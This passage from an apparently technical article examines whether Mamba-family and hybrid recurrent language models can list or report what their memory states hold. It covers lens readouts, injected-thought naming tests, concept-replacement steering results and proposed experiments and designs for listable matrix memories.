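| Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid with Mamba-2 and attention layers | 3.1 | – |

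The input ended with the last word of the list, with no request to recite it, and the models produced no answer. The figures describe what an experimenter can read from the states, so they can't show how many words a model could name.

These figures don't measure total memory either. When the researchers read 63 layers of Mamba-2 instead of 23, the top-five count rose from 3.1 to 6.7, although the model and its memory were the same. Nemotron's attention layers also keep a cache, which the lens doesn't read.

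It is also uncertain how much of the count reflects memory of particular words. The lens shows what a state makes the model likely to say, and a model partway through a list of cities is likely to say cities, some of which it has already read. Counting cities that were not on the list would show how many matches to expect without memory. The saved results give only the number of matching words, so they can't show whether the lens mostly found recent ones.

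### The reader's dictionary

The lens can produce a partial list by scoring each word in the model's vocabulary. It needs that vocabulary because the matrix alone doesn't determine a list.

A dictionary alone doesn't remove the ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues point out that there are more lens directions than dimensions, so many combinations of words give the same vector. They choose among these combinations by assuming that only a few words are active, each with a positive weight. Suppose "cat" has the direction (2,1), "dog" (0,3) and "owl" (2,4), and the vector is (2,4). A method that favors short lists would report "owl" alone, even if the vector was the sum of "cat" and "dog".

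The experimenter in the 80-word test also knew the right answers. Five words from each of 63 layers make up to 315 candidates, and in Mamba-2 about seven of them matched the list. A person with only the readout would have to decide which of them were correct.

The model has the same vocabulary in its output layer, but it doesn't have the lens. It reads its state with one query per matrix at each token, and later layers process the result. The lens combines thousands of queries from other texts and skips the later layers. The model's own queries may therefore fail to retrieve information that the lens recovers. The model can also use information that the lens misses, as it did with May.

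Other outside tools read delta-rule memories, but for different purposes. *ReaDy* gives recurrent states to a separate model that drafts the next few tokens. *DeltaTrace* (2026) traces an output back through the successive updates of a Gated DeltaNet memory to the input tokens that contributed to it. It needs an output to start from and the whole sequence of states, so it can't list the memory's contents from the final state alone.

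### Naming a planted word

In a separate test, Wang and Reid used a prompt much like Lindsey's, including its warning about injected thoughts. They added the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to a model's state while it processed the question asking whether it detected a thought. They then supplied the start of the answer: "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about the word". A trial succeeded if the injected word was the model's most likely next token.

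| Model | Successes, state injection | Successes, residual-stream injection |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 4 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 49 of 101 | 6 of 101 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 93 of 99 | 0 of 99 |

The injection raised "lightning" from 18,967th to first in Mamba-3 and from 25,338th to first in Nemotron. The state can therefore determine, through the network's ordinary output, which word the model gives. In Lindsey's terms, this is good evidence of grounding, but it doesn't show that the model registered the planted thought before naming it.

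The models never had to decide whether anything was there, because the opening already said "yes". A test of that decision would have to let the model answer "no" and include trials without an injection. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a similar opening with no injection, most often named "elephant". (The lens had already shown "elephant" during the question, so even this answer may have had an internal cause.)

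The injection was also eight times the average length of the state. In the two-item example, [[2,0],[1,3]] has length 3.7, so a comparable planted item would be about 30 long. Storing (30,0) under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the matrix to [[20,24],[1,3]]. The queries (1,0) and (0,1), which used to return different values, now return (20,1) and (24,3), both close to the direction of the planted value. When one item outweighs all the others, almost any query retrieves it, so naming it is much easier than naming one of 80 words of similar strength.

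Nemotron has 30 billion parameters, against 1.5 to 2.8 billion for the other models, and its training also differs, so its result doesn't show that hybrids are generally better at this. The test also doesn't cover unedited states, so nobody knows whether Nemotron could name any of the roughly three words the lens found in its state after the list.

### Naming a concept and using it

A model that can name something in its memory may still be unable to reason with it. Wang and Reid tested this by replacing one concept with another. In the naming task, the model's answer to a prompt for a country would have been "Canada" without the edit. They weakened the direction for "Canada", strengthened the one for "Brazil", and checked whether "Brazil" entered the model's top five answers. In the two-step task, they changed an unstated intermediate concept and checked whether the model gave the answer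 that followed from the new one. The table shows the results of editing only the state, using a method they call sign-guarded steering.

| Model | New concept named | Correct two-step answer | New concept given instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 65% of 446 | 1 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 77% of 335 | 2 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 91% of 728 | 16 of 90 | 14 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 79% of 621 | 5 of 90 | 31 of 90 |

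The two-step scores are low partly because the models answered only 20 to 49 of the 90 questions correctly even before any editing. For Mamba-1, the edits also covered fewer layers in the two-step task than in the naming task.

When the researchers also edited the residual stream, the models mostly named the new concept instead of using it to answer the question. In one question, the researchers replaced Einstein with Newton, so the correct first name was "Isaac", but all four models answered "Newton". Mamba-3 gave no correct two-step answers under this double edit and output the new concept itself in 74 of 90 trials. The transformer Pythia did the same in 72 trials when the researchers edited its residual stream, so the gap between naming a concept and using it isn't specific to recurrent states.

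Removing content from the state also suggested that the model may not use the information that can be read there. The researchers removed up to ten of the strongest word directions at each position in 33 layers of Mamba-2. The model still gave correct answers to all 37 questions it had answered correctly before.

In *Protected QL-Memory*, Nti (2025) found a similar separation in a small document classifier with a matrix memory. On a test that required the stored content, replacing each document's matrix with another document's lowered accuracy by about 86 percentage points. On the ordinary task of classifying news and reviews, the same swap changed the score by less than 0.002. The classifier could retrieve the stored content but evidently didn't need it for the ordinary task.

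### The missing test on delta-rule layers

No equivalent test of listing or self-report has been found so far for delta-rule layers or for test-time-trained (TTT) layers, whose fast weights learn from an error measure while the model reads. The closest is *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026), which examines how such a memory revises the value stored under an existing key. Freezing the fast weights more than quadrupled the perplexity of two trained models. Those models clearly rely on what their fast weights learn from the text, but the result doesn't show whether they can list it.

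A decisive experiment would compare four ways of accessing the same state. The model should have no attention layers, and it should read pairs it can't guess, such as invented names matched at random with common words, followed by some unrelated text. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains that each Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5 also keeps the features of the last few tokens separately and in order. Without the unrelated text, a model with such layers could recite the final pair from that short record.

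The experimenter would then save the state and restore it before each question, because every question writes to the memory. The four tests are:

1. Cued recall: give a stored name and ask for its word.
2. Judgement: give a name and ask whether it was on the list. Half the names should be new, and some of those should resemble stored ones.
3. Uncued listing: ask for all the pairs without naming any, and count the right, wrong and repeated answers.
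4. Outside reading: apply a lens or another decoder, fitted on other texts, to the same state, with no access to the text.

Listing and outside reading should be scored on the same number of guesses. If 32 of 1,000 possible words are on the list, 50 random guesses will include 1.6 of them on average, so scores have to be well above 1.6.

| Cued recall | Outside reading | Uncued listing | Most likely explanation |
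|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | the model can reach its contents without a cue from the user |
| good | good | poor | the contents are separable, but the model has no way to go through them |
| good | poor | poor | the information is there, but the reader can't separate it without the keys |
| poor | good | poor | the model's queries miss what the state still holds |

The judgement test shows how far the model's report about any one name can be trusted. If the model recalls stored words well but also accepts many new names as stored, it can answer "what goes with X?" but not "do you hold anything about X?"

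Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. Swapping the states of two lists, as Nti did with documents, would show whether the answers come from the state. Training some of the models to list, then testing them on new words and longer lists, would help show whether failures come from a lack of practice or a limit of the memory. Ferrara's models could report changes to their activity only after training on that task, so failure in an untrained model would be only weak evidence of such a limit.

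If a model did list its pairs, the experimenter could replace one of its answers with a different stored pair to test whether the model was cueing itself. If each answer cues the next, the rest of the list should change.

### Making a model able to list

A model can generate its own cues without any new components, but if each item is the cue for the next, one error can disrupt recall of every later item. With a 95 percent chance of success at each step, the model recalls a chain of 32 items without error only about 19 percent of the time. If it cues each item by position instead, an error affects only that item, and the model recalls about 30 of the 32 on average, although the position codes take up room in the keys.

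Once a model has recalled a word, a value-side read like the one in Dual DeltaNet could sometimes help it find the word's key. To start listing its stored words this way, the model would have to try every word in its vocabulary as a cue. With 65,536 words and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would accept about 655 words it had never stored.

Another possibility is a stored index. With plain addition, a matrix can keep a simple one if every key and every value ends in an extra 1. The two items from the first example become (2,1,1) under (1,0,1) and (0,3,1) under (0,1,1), and their sum is

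S = [[2,0,2],[1,3,4],[1,1,2]].

The query (0,0,1) returns (2,4,2), which is the sum of the two values followed by the number of items. The last row contains the sum of the keys, (1,1), and the count again. Ordinary queries end in 0, so the extra entries don't add crosstalk to the values they return.

These are the three totals in each cell of Goodrich and Mitzenmacher's listable table. A network with many such matrices could list its items by the same procedure if the slow weights sent each item to only a few matrices, chosen by the item's key. A matrix with a count of 1 would have its single item's key in the last row and its value in the last column. Some existing designs have part of this structure. Qian and colleagues describe one, Raven, in which each token changes only selected memory slots.

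The scheme doesn't work with the memories in current models. Decay would shrink the counts, and because the shared 1 makes the keys overlap, the delta rule would erase part of the older items. The algebra also doesn't include the steps that look for single items and subtract them. A designer would have to add those steps, or the model would have to learn them in training.

*DART* describes a less radical approach, with a separate state for each chunk of text. The network computes keys and values from these states for the current token. With chunks of 256 tokens, a text of 64,000 tokens leaves 250 separate memories. A model could in principle go through them in order, but it would still need a suitable cue for each item within a chunk.

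The attention layers in hybrids already provide a remedy, because a model can learn to go through their cache by position. Qwen3.5 has one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to lessons from training hybrids, one attention layer for every seven is too few to preserve recall. If an engineer limits the cache to recent tokens to save memory, the model can list only those tokens and can retrieve anything older only with a query that fits.
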